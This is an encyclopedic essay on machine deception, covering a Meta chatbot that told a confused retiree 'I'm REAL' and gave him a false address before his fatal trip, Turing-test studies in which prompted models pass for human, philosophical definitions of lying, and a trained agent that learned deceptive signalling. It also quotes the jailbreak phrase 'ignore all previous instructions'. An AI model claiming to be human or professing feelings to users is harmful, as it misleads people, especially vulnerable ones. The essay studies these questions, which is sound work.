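# Machine Deception and Simulated Social Life: Whether Machines That Pass for Human Deceive, and Whether the Harm Is Distinct

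## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Machine deception commonly refers to cases in which a computer program leads people to believe something false, most often that they are dealing with a human being or with something that cares about them. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. By the 1960s, at least one businessman had quarrelled with a program he took for a colleague. Jones and Bergen (2026) found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that chatbots can now pass for human in short text conversations. Millions of people also use companion chatbots, which sustain a personal relationship with their users. These programs produce simulated sociality, which is behaviour that imitates a social partner, with talk of feelings,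 memory, care or friendship.

Machines that pass for human raise two disputed questions. The first is whether a machine deceives anyone at all, since deception seems to require intent. The second is whether the harm these illusions cause needs its own moral and legal category, or whether the existing categories of fraud, manipulation and defective products already cover it.

### One conversation and three beliefs

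In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, set off with a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", a female chatbot character he had met on Facebook Messenger. Meta, which owns Facebook, had created the character. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructs the exchange from a transcript of about a thousand words that the family shared with Reuters. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and he wrote in the chat that he was confused. The chatbot's messages were flirtatious, professed more than sisterly feelings and proposed a meeting. He asked repeatedly whether she was real, and the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and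 a door code. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Wongbandue could have been wrong about who was speaking, since no human being wrote those messages. He could have been wrong about what the speaker felt, since a program can produce the word "blushing" without blushing or liking anyone. He could also have been wrong about whether a woman was waiting behind the door with that code, since none was. The suitcase is good evidence that he believed in the woman and the address. It is harder to tell whether he believed the professed affection, because he replied that they should wait and meet first.

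In an ordinary romance fraud the same three kinds of belief occur together, but they can also occur separately. Someone who knows she is typing to a program may still believe that it is fond of her. Someone who mistakes a shop's chatbot for a clerk may still get the right delivery date and price. Horwitz reports that Meta's internal standards allowed a chatbot to describe healing quartz crystals as the typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, and a patient could believe that while knowing it came from a chatbot.

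The beliefs also differ in how one could correct them. Whether a person or a program operates an account is a matter of fact, and Meta disclosed it on the screen. "AI" appeared in small type beneath Billie's name, and the chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, though the chatbot's first few texts pushed that notice out of view. Anyone can look for an address on a map. No comparable check exists for whether the chatbot has feelings, and a philosopher who thinks that machines might have them would not grant that the belief is false. An "AI" label is directly relevant only to who is speaking. In this case the beliefs did depend on one another, and Wongbandue's daughter thinks that he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not called itself real. She may be right, though his condition makes it hard to be sure.

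### Turing's game

Turing's game isolates the belief that one is talking to a human being. The game begins without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y, sends them questions and reads their typewritten answers. C has to say which of them is the woman. The man tries to make C answer wrongly, so if he is X and C asks how long X's hair is, he may describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should not listen to the other player, but this doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

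Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. He offers this as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considers too vague to discuss. If men passed for women in three games out of ten, a machine would match them if the interrogator also decided wrongly in three out of ten of its games. Turing gives no figure for how often the men succeed.

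It is also not quite clear whom the machine should imitate. In the opening description a woman still plays B, which suggests that the machine should pretend to be a woman. But a later passage gives B's part to a man, and the sample questions, about a sonnet, a sum and a chess position, have nothing to do with sex. The version that researchers now treat as standard does not specify anyone's sex. One human and one machine answer questions, each claims to be the human, and an interrogator who guesses at random will be right half the time. People call this the Turing test, and they still use Turing's word "witnesses" for those who answer the questions.

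The numbers most often quoted as the pass mark, five minutes and 70 per cent, come from a different part of Turing's paper. He believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of roughly a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. As Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, this is a forecast about machines around the year 2000. It is not part of the criterion. A program that interrogators correctly identified in seven games out of ten would fulfil the forecast but fail the criterion, because it would still be easy enough to tell from a person.

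In every version of the test, the witnesses have unequal tasks. The human witness only has to be honest, and an interrogator who believes her believes something true. The machine succeeds only if the interrogator mistakes it for a human. Jones and Bergen record the standing objection that this makes the test too hard on the machine. Turing's sample dialogue gives an idea of what the machine's task involves. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error or say whether the witness is a machine. But he does remark that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine. A machine pretending to be a man has the opposite problem, so it does best to answer slowly and sometimes make mistakes. Jones and Bergen delayed their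 machine witnesses' messages by an amount that grew with the number of characters in the text.

*AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's news page on the study, quotes Cameron Jones calling the test "a game about lying for the models". The paper itself refers to deceiving, which it explains as leading people to believe falsely that the model is a real person. Lying and deceiving are different, and a machine might do one without the other.

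### Lying, deceiving and their neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying before discussing objections to it. On this definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. Whether someone has lied depends only on what the speaker says, believes and intends, so a child who falsely tells her mother that she has no homework has lied even if her mother doesn't believe her.

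Deception, by contrast, succeeds only if someone ends up with a false belief. The encyclopedia takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding, and he sends them to the cemetery, believing the man is somewhere else. But the comrade happens to have gone to the cemetery, and the guards find him there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where his comrade was, because their belief was true.

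One can also create a false belief without saying anything false. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Mary has not lied on the traditional definition, although she is trying to mislead John. A customer service chatbot that truthfully wrote "I have been answering questions all day" might mislead a customer in the same way. Conduct can also mislead without any statement, as when an unmarried person wears a wedding ring. The delay that Jones and Bergen added to their machines' messages is another example, since a pause states nothing but helps the messages look as if somebody typed them.

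Pretending is different again, provided that the audience knows it is pretence. Actors, novelists and people who tell jokes make untrue statements without meaning anyone to believe them. The encyclopedia adds the servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that Madam is not at home, when both understand this to mean that she does not wish to see him. These cases depend on a shared understanding, which can fail or which someone can abuse. In the encyclopedia's example of abuse, a con artist in a shabby bar jokes that he drinks there because he is a billionaire, hoping his listener will think he really is rich and is joking to hide it.

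A chatbot that plays a character raises the same difficulty. If a user sets up a romantic story and asks the character whether she is real, "I'm REAL" is a line in the story. Horwitz writes that Wongbandue never expressed any wish for romantic role play. The chatbot could give both users the same answer, but only the first would be pretending.

People can cause false beliefs through honest error. A politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and sincerely believes it, has not lied if no weapons turn up. He has brought people to a false belief, which is all that the gloss in Jones and Bergen's paper mentions, yet most speakers would hesitate to call this deception, just as they would if a stranger gave a traveller wrong directions in good faith. Deceiving someone must therefore involve more than causing a mistake. Many philosophers hold that it requires an intention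 to mislead, while others look for the missing element elsewhere, and much of the argument about machines depends on who is right.

### What a language model does

It is hard to say which of these descriptions could apply to a chatbot without a rough idea of how it works. A large language model is a program that engineers train on a very large amount of text to produce likely continuations. In training, the program receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Engineers repeat this an enormous number of times. To write a reply, the trained model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Engineers also train the model to follow instructions,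 using feedback that rewards some replies over others.

The model continues a text made up of a prompt, meaning written instructions, and the conversation so far. A persona prompt is a set of instructions about what sort of person to play. Jones and Bergen used one that described a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also ran a version without the character, which announced a Turing test and then gave the instruction "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." Both versions included recent news and other facts a real participant would know, such as the pay for taking part.

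In these experiments, the researchers wrote the aim to mislead in plain English, and the model composed the individual false sentences as the conversation went along. Something similar probably holds for Big sis Billie. Meta created the character, an older sister and confidante, and its standards did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people. It is unlikely that any employee wrote the words "I'm REAL" for Wongbandue or chose the door code. A flirtatious character in a story would probably say yes if a man asked whether she existed, and a program that produces likely continuations can give the same answer. This description does not settle whether such a program has anything that deserves to be called belief or intention, but it does explain why some people think the deceiver is the model, others think it is the company that gave the model a character, and others think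 there is no deceiver.

### Two questions that need separate answers

Does a machine that passes for human, or for a friend, deceive? Does the harm that follows need its own category? An incident from the 1960s is one reason to think that answering the first question does not answer the second.

In *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript of that decade, Daniel Bobrow tells how a vice president of his firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman, came into the computer room one Saturday morning hoping to use the machine for a sales demonstration. A programmer had left a note on the teletype for people who wanted to try a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot that turned a user's remarks back into questions. The note said to type messages there and end each one with a period. The vice president took this to mean that the teletype was connected to the one in Bobrow's house. When he typed that he might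 make some additional sales, the program asked why he was not sure. When he typed that this was ridiculous, it asked what he meant. He finally demanded a telephone call but forgot the period, so he got no reply. He then rang Bobrow, woke him and asked why Bobrow was being so snotty. Bobrow needed some time to convince him that he had been arguing with the computer.

The vice president was completely mistaken about who was speaking, though nobody had set out to create that impression. The note was accurate. The program's author had not designed it to impersonate Bobrow, and the vice president, unlike an interrogator in Turing's game, did not know there was anything to judge. The only harm was a bad temper and an interrupted sleep, but the same mistake could have lost the firm a customer, which would have been as real a loss as one caused by a deceiver.

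The reverse case is at least as common. The participants in Jones and Bergen's experiments came for course credit or payment and knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine. When they chose the wrong one, it was partly because someone had written a prompt to produce that mistake, so if a machine or its makers can deceive at all, this looks like an instance. It is hard to see what complaint the participants would have, since they had agreed to a game in which this might happen and lost only a few minutes.

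Existing law divides the cases in yet another way. Fraud generally requires that somebody knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, so a fraud charge depends heavily on whether there was a deceiver and who it was. A product defect claim usually depends on whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. A chatbot that sends a confused man out at night to an invented address might meet that test whether or not anyone or anything intended to deceive him. Believing that machines deceive, even constantly, therefore does not commit anyone to wanting new rules, and a person could want new rules for what machines do to people while believing that they never deceive.

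## How a machine passes for human, and what the tests measured

The most thorough evidence that people mistake programs for humans comes from Jones and Bergen. They released a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, in March 2025, and the version they published in May 2026 added a longer follow-up experiment. For the original experiments, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 paid participants through the research recruitment website Prolific. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not decide afterwards what would count as a pass.

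### Five minutes on a split screen

Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as human witness, in random order. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and wrote first in both. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to say which witness was human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and the median conversation had eight messages, so a typical interrogator sent each witness about four messages before deciding.

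Participants met a different machine in each of their four rounds as interrogator, from a pool of six: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without the persona prompt, OpenAI's older GPT-4o without the prompt, and the 1960s program ELIZA. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so random guessing would give a win rate of about 50 per cent.

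| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The researchers included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were guessing at random. A machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human, but bored participants who click at random would produce the same result. If the interrogators had been doing that, ELIZA would also have won about half its games.

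Random clicking pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent, but never past it. Inattention might therefore explain LLaMa's 45 per cent among the undergraduates, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because it is not significantly below half, but it cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. Something in those conversations must have misled the interrogators. "Indistinguishable" is not quite the right word for GPT-4.5, because interrogators picked it as the human more often than chance would predict.

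Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, regard any result above 50 per cent as a sign of a faulty experiment, because a machine should at best equal a human. But interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people write, and if that idea is wrong, a machine can fit it better than a person does. Their complaint that the interrogators did badly against ELIZA is harder to dismiss. ELIZA's win rate of 23 per cent would result if interrogators guessed at random in a little under half of the games and always caught ELIZA in the rest. Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for a correct verdict and did not test whether participants had understood the instructions.

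### The prompt

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and results in the older experiments also depended on the prompt's wording. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators talked to one witness at a time and judged whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 human in 50 per cent of 855 games under the most successful prompt and in 6 per cent of 18 games under the least successful. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reused the most successful prompt, which told the model not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths.

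Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models, so 73 per cent is the score of the best combination they found. GPT-4o's 21 per cent probably understates what that model could do, because they tested it only without the persona. In an earlier one-witness test, interrogators judged it human 77 per cent of the time when it had a persona.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object to personas of this kind. They compare such personas to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot modelled on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which the organisers of an earlier contest declared had passed. An interrogator excuses many mistakes from a boy writing in a foreign language, and may also excuse them from a shy young person who is bad at maths. This objection is serious if the test is meant to measure intelligence, but it matters much less if the question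 is whether people end up with a false belief, since human impostors also choose roles that excuse their mistakes.

A weakness of the one-witness format is that interrogators often mistake real people for machines. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in Jones and Bergen's earlier work, interrogators judged human witnesses to be human 66 per cent of the time. The largest experiment of this type was "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of games against a bot. Some human players imitated chatbots for fun, which makes both figures hard to interpret. In the two-witness format, the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is human and can compare the two directly.

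### What interrogators asked and what misled them

In 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games, the interrogator made small talk, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. In half of the games, the interrogator asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Questions about knowledge or reasoning came up in 12 per cent of games, and in 19 per cent the interrogator asked whether the witness was human.

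Interrogators did best with two less popular tactics: typing something bizarre, such as a string of random keys, and trying a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). They did worst when they asked about the weather or human experience. Jones and Bergen suggest that questions about human experience failed because the text used to train these models is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. They also warn that the people who tried jailbreaks may have been better interrogators anyway.

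When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style (27 per cent), such as a typo that they took as a sign of a human, or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many said they could just tell. Verdicts were more accurate when they rested on how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or on a witness not knowing something that any AI would know. Neither age, knowledge of language models, nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made interrogators more accurate.

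The undergraduates were better than the Prolific workers at telling every machine from a human. They asked more logic and maths questions, but they also did better with nearly every other kind. The UC San Diego paper suggests that this was because the students shared a campus and could quiz each other about it. If so, machines should pass less often when the interrogator and the human witness have a lot in common.

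In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). Finnish has much less training text than English, and its spoken and written forms differ a good deal. Earlier studies had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as majority Finns. The researchers therefore predicted, and registered in advance, that Finnish judges would spot the machine, ChatGPT 5.2, more often than chance. Each judge typed a question, saw two answers appear together, chose the one they thought was human and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict.

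In their final verdicts, judges were correct in 17 of the 36 games, incorrect in 16 and undecided in 3. The machine passed by the registered standard because this result did not differ significantly from chance. But that standard is easy to meet with a small sample. The judges were right in 52 per cent of the 33 games they decided, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the result) of about 35 to 67 per cent. Finnish judges in general might therefore be able to identify this machine two times in three. The judges would have needed 23 correct verdicts out of 33 for the machine to fail.

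There is stronger evidence that colloquial Finnish misled the judges. Sixteen of them cited it as a sign of a human author, in 23 judgements, of which 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. If the 17 decided judgements were coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 400 tries. That calculation treats the judgements as independent, though some judges made more than one.

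In one game, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One said, in slangy Finnish with a comma missing, not to worry so much about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge took the first witness for the human because of the slang and the missing comma, but it was the machine. Judges who relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories or tastes, were right somewhat more often than wrong. In earlier games between people, language had been the most reliable way to catch an impostor, so judges who relied on it here were using a method that works on people.

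The setup also helped the machine by preventing judges from using length or speed to identify it. The program gave it the length of the human's answer and instructed it to write about the same amount, and both answers appeared at once.

### Imitating someone the interrogator knows

In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, a machine must pass for a particular person among people who know them. An interrogator chats with two players together, a "target" who behaves naturally and an "impersonator" who pretends to be the target. They have ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The organisers disqualify anyone who asks about shared memories, because a question about last year's birthday present would immediately reveal the impersonator.

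One author served as the target. The machine was a language model that could search ten years of his private messages, and his friends and colleagues played the other parts. When he played against the machine, interrogators correctly chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the machine took his place and a friend tried to impersonate him. Interrogators thought the machine was the real man in 7 of those 10.

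Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The 95 per cent intervals run from about 43 to 82 per cent for the first and about 40 to 89 per cent for the second, so the author's friends might be close to guessing or might recognise him four times in five. Wellyanto and colleagues say they rest their case on the game, not these rates. They also mention a parallel project in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from someone they knew. Current methods failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers, which fits the idea that shared knowledge protects people. The ban on personal questions removes much of that protection.

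### Older machines and longer questioning

Other researchers ran three-party tests with older models and got the opposite result. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. They excluded people from computer science and philosophy because Turing had said the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. Only one of 37 interrogators mistook the machine for the human. In a smaller experiment by Restrepo Echavarría, held over WhatsApp with about seven minutes a game, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. If they had guessed at random, the chance of exactly nine correct guesses would have been 0.98 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues report that he mistook this number for the machine's probability of passing.

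Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to claim a machine has passed, and that short games may explain such claims. An interrogator with five minutes has to split the time between two witnesses, and a machine can use it up with long answers. Temtsin's participants, who had no time limit, took more than five minutes on average. But the machine they questioned was also older than GPT-4.5, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the time limit. Even in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4o without a persona as the machine 79 per cent of the time.

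Jones and Bergen's follow-up gives better evidence about the effect of conversation length. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games, and made every game last the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the earlier study. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. According to Temtsin and colleagues, interrogators mistook the machine for the human in 56 per cent of games against LLaMa and 59 per cent of games against GPT-5, both given the persona prompt.

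The GPT figures come from different models, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of time. The LLaMa figures compare the same model with the same kind of participant, and its win rate fell from 65 per cent at five minutes to 56 per cent at fifteen. The five-minute rate has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the drop could be partly luck. But in the shorter games, too, interrogators did better against LLaMa the longer the game lasted. Extra time probably helps interrogators somewhat, though both machines still won at least half of their fifteen-minute games.

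The Finnish test had no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. The median judge asked only five questions and was answering someone else's questions in between, so the amount of questioning was closer to that of a five-minute chat.

Participants' effort may also matter more than how long they talk. Rahimov and colleagues gave the same ready-made language model an easy test and a harder one. In the easy test, people talked to a single partner for two minutes and earned a flat 50 cents. In the harder test, they took a short quiz on the instructions, then talked to a human and the machine side by side for five minutes. Both the interrogator and the human witness earned another 50 cents if the interrogator was right. The model passed the easy test and failed the harder one. Because the tests differed in so many ways, it is unclear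 which difference exposed the machine. The harder test lasted no longer than Jones and Bergen's original games, but its participants exchanged 14 messages per conversation, compared with eight in those games.

Patient interrogators with money at stake, who knew which tricks work, would probably catch GPT-4.5 more often than undergraduates making small talk did. It's unclear how much more often, because the untimed test that machines clearly failed used an older model. The difference may not matter much for deception. Someone who answers a stranger's message is more likely to make small talk than to type random keys, and usually doesn't have a real human in the next window for comparison.

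### From a wrong verdict to a false belief

A machine wins these games when the judge gives a wrong verdict, which is weaker evidence of a false belief than it looks. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to choose even when they had no idea, so guessing alone would give the machine a win half the time. Segersven and Henttonen handled this better by counting a verdict as undecided if the judge marked it "uncertain".

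The win rates in Jones and Bergen's study give a minimum for how often interrogators were mistaken and not merely unsure. If nobody saw through GPT-4.5, and everyone without a definite belief guessed, the guesses would split evenly between the program and the human. A win rate of 73 per cent then requires that interrogators believed the program was the human in 46 per cent of games. If some interrogators did see through it, that share must be higher. The same calculation for LLaMa, which won 56 per cent of its games, gives a minimum of 12 per cent. At a win rate of exactly 50 per cent the minimum is zero, so a machine can pass the Turing test without giving anyone a false belief, as long as no interrogator can tell which is which.

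GPT-4.5 did more than that, probably by making many false statements. When an interrogator asks about its job or its morning, any answer that stays in character is false, because a program has neither. The slang and feigned ignorance also mislead, but without stating anything.

The interrogators, however, knew that one of the windows held a machine, so they were mistaken only about which one. Their suspicion makes the result more impressive as a measure of what the programs can do, but it also makes the games a poor model of ordinary deception, whose victims suspect nothing.

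Both prompts also told the model to pass for human, so the experiment cannot show whether a language model would try to do so unprompted. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. The Finnish experiment suggests that this second ability has improved, although the researchers there also set the aim. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator, rather than writing a persona themselves. The model produced a page of advice on being forgetful, evasive and slightly inconsistent, including an instruction to claim to be human if asked.

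ELIZA's rules contain nothing about passing for human, yet Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose it over a real person in 31 of 133 games.

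## The view that deceiving requires an intention

Those 31 interrogators were wrong about ELIZA, but few people would say that ELIZA deceived them. Many philosophers would explain this by saying that one can only deceive on purpose, and a set of rules for turning remarks into questions has no purposes. If this intentional account of deception is right, and language models also have no purposes, then GPT-4.5 deceived nobody either, however often it won.

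### What deceiving requires

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Edwin Mahon starts from a dictionary definition of deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. He thinks this is too broad, because it implies that a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light. It also implies that Steffi deceives Paul if she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he assumes she means C. S. Lewis. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, which excludes both cases. Philosophers who accept this definition can still say that Steffi misled Paul, since people can mislead by accident.

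The requirement that deceivers believe the opposite of what they convey has a counterexample. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. It is natural to say that he deceived her. The philosopher Thomas Carson therefore requires only that the deceiver not believe what he gets the other person to believe. A program with no beliefs would meet this requirement automatically, but to deceive someone it would still have to cause the false belief intentionally.

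The way the deceiver causes the belief also matters. Andrew deceives Ben if he convinces him that there are vampires in England by writing a book that purports to prove it, but not if he produces the same belief by operating on Ben's brain. Mahon's version of the definition therefore requires the deceiver to bring about evidence on which the victim bases the belief. A chatbot's slang and its talk about its job are evidence of this sort, so machines can meet this condition.

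Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan widened the definition of deception to include letting someone go on believing something false, as adults do when they don't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. They also included keeping someone from learning a truth, for instance by hiding the part of a newspaper that reports an earthquake. A good objection in the encyclopedia is that a person who never hears about the earthquake is ignorant of it but not mistaken about it. Chisholm and Feehan also thought that people can deceive unintentionally, so theirs is among the accounts that don't require an intention.

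### What lying adds

Lying is narrower, and philosophers have attacked every part of its traditional definition.

Lying requires making a statement, so wearing a wig or faking a limp is not lying. Some writers would drop this condition and count withholding information as lying, but then lying would be the same as intentionally deceiving. Chisholm and Feehan hold that a speaker who states something intends the hearer to think that the speaker is using the words in one of their standard senses. If they are right, a program without intentions cannot state that it is human, so it cannot lie about being human.

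The liar must also believe the statement is false, though critics think it is enough if she doesn't believe it to be true. She must be addressing another person, too. If Mickey and Danny know the FBI is listening to their telephone call, and Mickey mentions a pick-up at midnight to mislead the agents, he has not lied to them on the traditional definition, because he was talking to Danny. This condition has trouble with the case of a householder who wonders whether there are burglars downstairs and shouts that he is bringing his rifle, when he doesn't have one. He seems to be lying even though there may be nobody there.

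The most disputed point is whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Carson imagines a student who tells a college dean that he did not cheat. The student doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean punishes only those who confess. If this is a lie, one can lie without intending to deceive. Carson suggests that to lie is to guarantee the truth of something one does not believe. Others reply that the student isn't lying, or that he does intend to deceive after all. Ordinary speakers seem closest to the second reply. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, cites 2017 research by Rutschmann and Wiegmann in which most people classed such bald-faced lies as lies but also thought that the speaker intended to deceive. Even if lying doesn't require this intention, that would do little to show that machines lie, because a machine would still have to guarantee the truth of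 what it says, and giving a guarantee also seems to require a mind.

### Whether a machine can intend anything

According to the argument that machines cannot deceive, deceiving people requires intending to give them a belief that one takes to be false. Only something with a mind can intend anything, and a language model has no mind, so it cannot deceive. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise.

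The claim that deceiving requires an intention is partly a claim about how to use a word, and it appeals mainly because it separates Steffi from a swindler. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a looser definition, on which a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers where users predictably misinterpret them, whatever is going on inside it. They also point out that this definition does not suit researchers who hope to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings, because those researchers need a definition on which the workings make a difference.

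Whether only a mind can have intentions depends on what an intention requires. According to Kneer, most scholars think that doing something intentionally involves something like a desire to bring it about and some knowledge or belief that one is doing so. He argues that machines can have modest versions of both. A delivery robot with a map and a destination holds information about the world and has a goal that guides its movements. That may be enough if an intention is whatever plays this role in producing behaviour, but it is not enough if an intention has to matter to whoever has it, because the robot does not care whether the parcel arrives. Kneer advises care with words like "wants" and "believes".

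It is hard to show that language models have no mind, though people often assert it with great confidence. Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions, or can assert anything. Engineers train models to produce likely continuations of text, but that leaves open what a model has to develop internally to produce them. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that information inside a model is a belief only if the model uses it to produce suitable behaviour, and that states can be belief-like to a greater or lesser degree. If intentions also come in degrees, there may be no sharp answer to whether a given model deceives in the traditional sense.

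### Intention defined by behaviour

One way round the dispute about minds is to define belief and intention by what an agent does and what it would do if things were different. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use definitions of this kind, which Francis Rhys Ward had developed with other colleagues. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is a sufficient reason for it to choose one policy (a way of acting) over another. Roughly, it would not mind switching to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. One agent then deceives another about a proposition if

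1. it intentionally causes the other agent's decision,
2. the other agent has a false belief about the proposition, and
3. it does not believe the proposition itself.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller has a 90% chance of being strong and a 10% chance of being weak, and only the signaller knows which it is. It either defends or retreats. A second player sees this move and decides whether to attack, which benefits the second player only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for making the move that suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreating. If a weak signaller retreats, it reveals that it is weak, so the second player attacks and the signaller scores 1. If it defends, the second player takes it for a strong one and doesn't attack, so it scores 2.

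If the other player were certain to hold back, the weak signaller would do better to retreat and score 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, so it prevents the attack intentionally. The other player falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the definition of belief it has no belief about its own strength either way. As in Carson's version of the traditional definition, it is enough that the signaller doesn't believe it is strong, so all three conditions hold. Sahbane and colleagues trained a program as the signaller without any safeguard, and it learned to play this way.

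A Turing test has a similar structure. The persona-prompted model is the signaller, the decision is the interrogator's verdict, and the proposition is that this witness is human. An interrogator who picks the machine acts as though she had observed that it was human, and would have picked the other witness had she observed that it wasn't. On the behavioural definition, she therefore has a false belief. She would have one even if she had tossed a coin, so the definition does not distinguish interrogators who were mistaken from those who were merely guessing. The model writes as a human because it was prompted to. It would presumably write the same things whatever it had "observed" about its own nature, and if so, by the same definition, it does not believe that it is human.

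That leaves the question of whether the model intentionally causes the verdict. One could test this by telling it that the interrogator will choose it whatever it writes. If it then dropped the slang and answered as an AI, that would suggest it had used the slang in order to win. If it carried on as before, winning would not have been its reason. Jones and Bergen's win rates do not show which is true, because no verdict in their games was fixed in advance. ELIZA's rules produce the same replies whatever depends on them, so it intends nothing and deceives nobody. The researchers clearly meet the condition, because they tried several prompts to find one that would make the machine win, and they would have had no reason to do so if it had been certain to win anyway.

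The three conditions also include cases that are not deception. Suppose a shopkeeper truthfully advertises a sale to attract a customer. The customer thinks the shop is a family business and would stay away if he knew it belonged to a chain. The shopkeeper knows it belongs to a chain, but she has never said anything about it and doesn't know what he thinks. She intentionally causes his decision to come in, and he has a false belief about the shop that she doesn't share. Yet she has not deceived him, because nothing she did gave him that belief. The traditional definition correctly excludes this case because it requires the deceiver to cause the false belief, not just the decision.

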